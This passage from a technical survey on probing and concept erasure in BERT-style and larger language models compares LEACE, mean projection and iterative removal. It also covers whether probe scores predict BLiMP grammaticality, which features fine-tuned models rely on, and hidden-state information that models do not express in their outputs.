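Repeated probing removed 779, 765 and 240 directions, while the other two methods removed 41, 45 and 12. Removing dependency labels with LEACE lowers the score by about 7 points instead of 85, and the 45 part-of-speech tags matter more than dependencies. Most of the damage that Elazar and colleagues measured for these two properties therefore probably came from the removal method. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large, and the masked test showed the same pattern.

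In the first two rows, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions found by repeated probing. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that this method can't establish that BERT uses these properties. The control may also have been too harsh. In the masked test, removing the 738 directions for dependency labels reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425, because many overlapped. Random directions hardly overlap, so removing 738 of them would remove nearly 738 dimensions.

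The newer methods only partly address Kumar and colleagues' objection. Suppose that contradiction and "never" are either both present or both absent in 80% of the example's sentence pairs. The average for pairs with "never" then becomes (0.6, 1.4), so mean projection also removes part of the contradiction feature. LEACE has the same limitation, because it necessarily changes any feature that correlates with the property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes an alternative, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the hidden states and the task label. The paper also distinguishes removing an attribute from the whole dataset from removing it separately within each task class.

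Correlation is a particular problem in word prediction, because a word nearly determines its part of speech. To predict "the" in one place and "run" in another, BERT's hidden states must differ, and these differences also reveal the part of speech. Removing part of speech from the last layer therefore almost inevitably lowers accuracy, even if BERT has no separate representation of it.

### Layers and non-linear information

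Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to remove part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. Removal had only a mild effect on word prediction before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, whereas Liu and colleagues' part-of-speech probe scored highest at layer 6. The layer where a property is easiest to decode need not be the layer where removing it affects word prediction most.

Removing a property at a low layer may have little effect even if the model uses it there, because later layers may rebuild it. Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one layer and trained new probes on the layers above. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers and the words were visible, the new probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. When they removed it from a higher layer, the probes scored 17 to 46 points below normal.

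To prevent such recovery, Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information at every layer of several left-to-right models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal left it at 0.69. They call this strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech. However, three of the four Pythia models ended up with a higher loss than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model missing only part-of-speech information should do better than this baseline, so the procedure probably deleted other information too.

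LEACE also leaves non-linear information in place. In the earlier XOR example, the hidden state is (a, b) and the label is 1 if the two bits differ. The average hidden state is (0.5, 0.5) for both labels, so LEACE would change nothing, and a task head with a hidden layer could still compute the label perfectly. If removal has no effect, the model may still be using the property in a non-linear form.

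This objection matters less for a fine-tuned BERT with a linear task head. An engineer can apply LEACE to the vectors that enter the head, leave the head's weights unchanged, and compare task accuracy with the accuracy after removing random directions. This test is more specific than Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi's, which removed whole layers. The engineer should also run Kumar and colleagues' check by training a classifier on data where the property never varies and confirming that removal doesn't reduce its accuracy.

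### Parse trees and grammatical preferences

Another test of a probe score's value is whether it predicts the model's behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues compared 32 models on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are nearly the same, but only one is grammatical, as in "The owner of the dogs sleeps" and "The owner of the dogs sleep". A model succeeds if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

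They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover parse trees: Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a variant that only rotates and rescales the hidden states, and a probe that picks the word that each word depends on. They then used each probe's score on the grammatical sentences to predict BLiMP accuracy across the models.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
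| Rotation and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Word depended on | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of the three relationships is statistically significant. The slope of 0.133 means that models with structural probe scores ten points higher scored on average 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. Probe scores account for about 5% of the variation between models (adjusted R² = 0.049). But with 32 models, the estimate is imprecise. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the slope of about −0.04 to +0.30, so a modest relationship is still possible.

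BLiMP covers 13 grammatical phenomena, and probe scores significantly predicted accuracy on only one, the agreement of words such as "herself" with the noun they refer to. Even this may be a coincidence, because Agarwal and colleagues found that the scores of a control probe significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms. They had trained that probe to predict distances between GloVe vectors, a task that has little to do with syntax.

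They also checked whether the structural probe recovered the one link that should decide a sentence pair, which in the example is the link between "owner" and "sleeps". The probe succeeded if it found this link, and the model succeeded if it preferred the right sentence. On three of the four difficult sets they examined, probe and model both succeeded or both failed in only 40 to 60% of cases for most models. If each succeeded half the time, independently of the other, this would happen in 50% of cases.

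These findings fit the pattern in Graichen and colleagues' review, where probes succeeded about equally often on all phenomena while the models' behaviour varied. But models may still use syntax. The three probes test only for trees encoded in particular linear forms, and a model could prefer the right sentence by using the subject's grammatical number without encoding the whole tree in one of those forms.

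The study also can't show whether a change in one model's probe score goes with a change in its behaviour, because Agarwal and colleagues didn't fine-tune or distil any of the 32 pre-trained models. They included RoBERTa and ELECTRA but not BERT. BERT and its student DistilBERT can both predict masked words, so a researcher could run BLiMP and structural probes on both models and compare the drop in BLiMP score from teacher to student with the drop in probe score.

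### Predicting which feature a fine-tuned model will use

Decodability seems more useful for predicting what a model will learn in fine-tuning. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) examined why pre-trained models often rely on superficial cues after fine-tuning, even though probes find rich linguistic features in them beforehand. They found that two factors together help predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model: how easily a probe can decode the feature after pre-training, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provides for using it.

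Suppose an engineer fine-tunes BERT to detect wrong verb forms, and nearly all the faulty training sentences happen to contain "there". Both the verb form and the word "there" predict the label. If "there" is easier to decode, the model will probably rely on it, unless the training data contains enough sentences in which the two features predict different labels. The engineer could use a probe to spot this risk before fine-tuning, but would also need to examine the training data.

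*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when several features predict the label, models tend to favour the one that is easiest to decode from the untrained network, sometimes even when another feature predicts the label better. Training suppressed the features a model didn't use, but many remained partly decodable. A fall in a probe's score after fine-tuning may therefore be a sign that the model has stopped using the property, but a score above chance doesn't show that the model still uses the property.

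Which feature a neural network uses also depends on the amount of data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), description length predicted the dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends Lovering and colleagues' work to models that learn from rewards instead of labelled examples.

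*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu et al., 2022) found that probing results can also predict a model's performance after fine-tuning. This is useful for choosing a model, but it is weaker evidence about what the model uses, because better pre-training may raise both probing and fine-tuning scores even if the fine-tuned model never uses the probed property. Agarwal and colleagues included their GloVe control because of this problem.

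If Lovering and colleagues' result also holds for distilled models, a student in which syntax is harder to decode should be more likely than its teacher to learn a superficial cue. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning both models on the same deliberately biased data.

### Information that is missing from the output

Models can also fail to express information that a probe finds. Fedzechkina and colleagues' probes recovered nearly everything about an image from the hidden states of vision-language models. They also probed the models' scores for the answers "Yes" and "No" to a question about the image. These two scores mainly contained information that could change the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image.

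A language model's hidden states can also distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than its sentence probabilities do. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 50,000 sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the corrupted versions. The probe outperformed sentence probability on BLiMP and CoLA, although it was not trained on sentences from either benchmark. It did worse than probability at recognising implausible but grammatical sentences, so it was not just measuring how likely a sentence is.

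The English-trained probe also worked in other languages, though not always better than probability. With Gemma 2 9B, its AUC on Swedish sentences was 0.83, compared with 0.66 for probability. But on Dutch sentence pairs, it chose the grammatical sentence 84% of the time, compared with 86% for probability.

*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) found that an even simpler probe could tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using the hidden states of 25 models. The probe uses the difference between the average hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which is the direction that mean projection would remove. It worked across many grammatical phenomena and, to some degree, across languages.

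These results make Agarwal and colleagues' findings harder to interpret. BLiMP scores depend on sentence probabilities, which also reflect word frequency and plausibility, so a model whose hidden states represent grammaticality well may still get a BLiMP pair wrong. Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical also tests its ability to answer questions about language. Li and Kim cite earlier work showing that such prompts underestimate grammatical ability.

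For spoken emphasis, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, compared probing with prompting on the same words. The task was to predict from the text of an audiobook whether the reader gave each word no emphasis, some or a lot. These are their results for the language model Qwen3.8 27B and for BERT-base:

| Method | Accuracy |
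|---|---|
| Each word's most common label in the training data | 62.0 |
| Qwen, prompt without examples | 58.6 |
| Qwen, prompt with 500 examples | 62.0 |
| Qwen, linear probe on the embedding layer | 62.9 |
| Qwen, linear probe on the best layer | 66.7 |
| BERT-base, linear probe on the best layer | 64.6 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 68.5 |

Prompting Qwen did no better than a table of each word's usual emphasis, while the probe on Qwen's best layer did almost five points better. The probe had an advantage because it learned from up to 116,263 labelled utterances, while the prompt contained at most 500. But the gap remained after Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recalibrated the model's answers to allow for systematic errors. For words that readers emphasise only in some contexts, the probe distinguished those contexts from the others better than the model's answers did.
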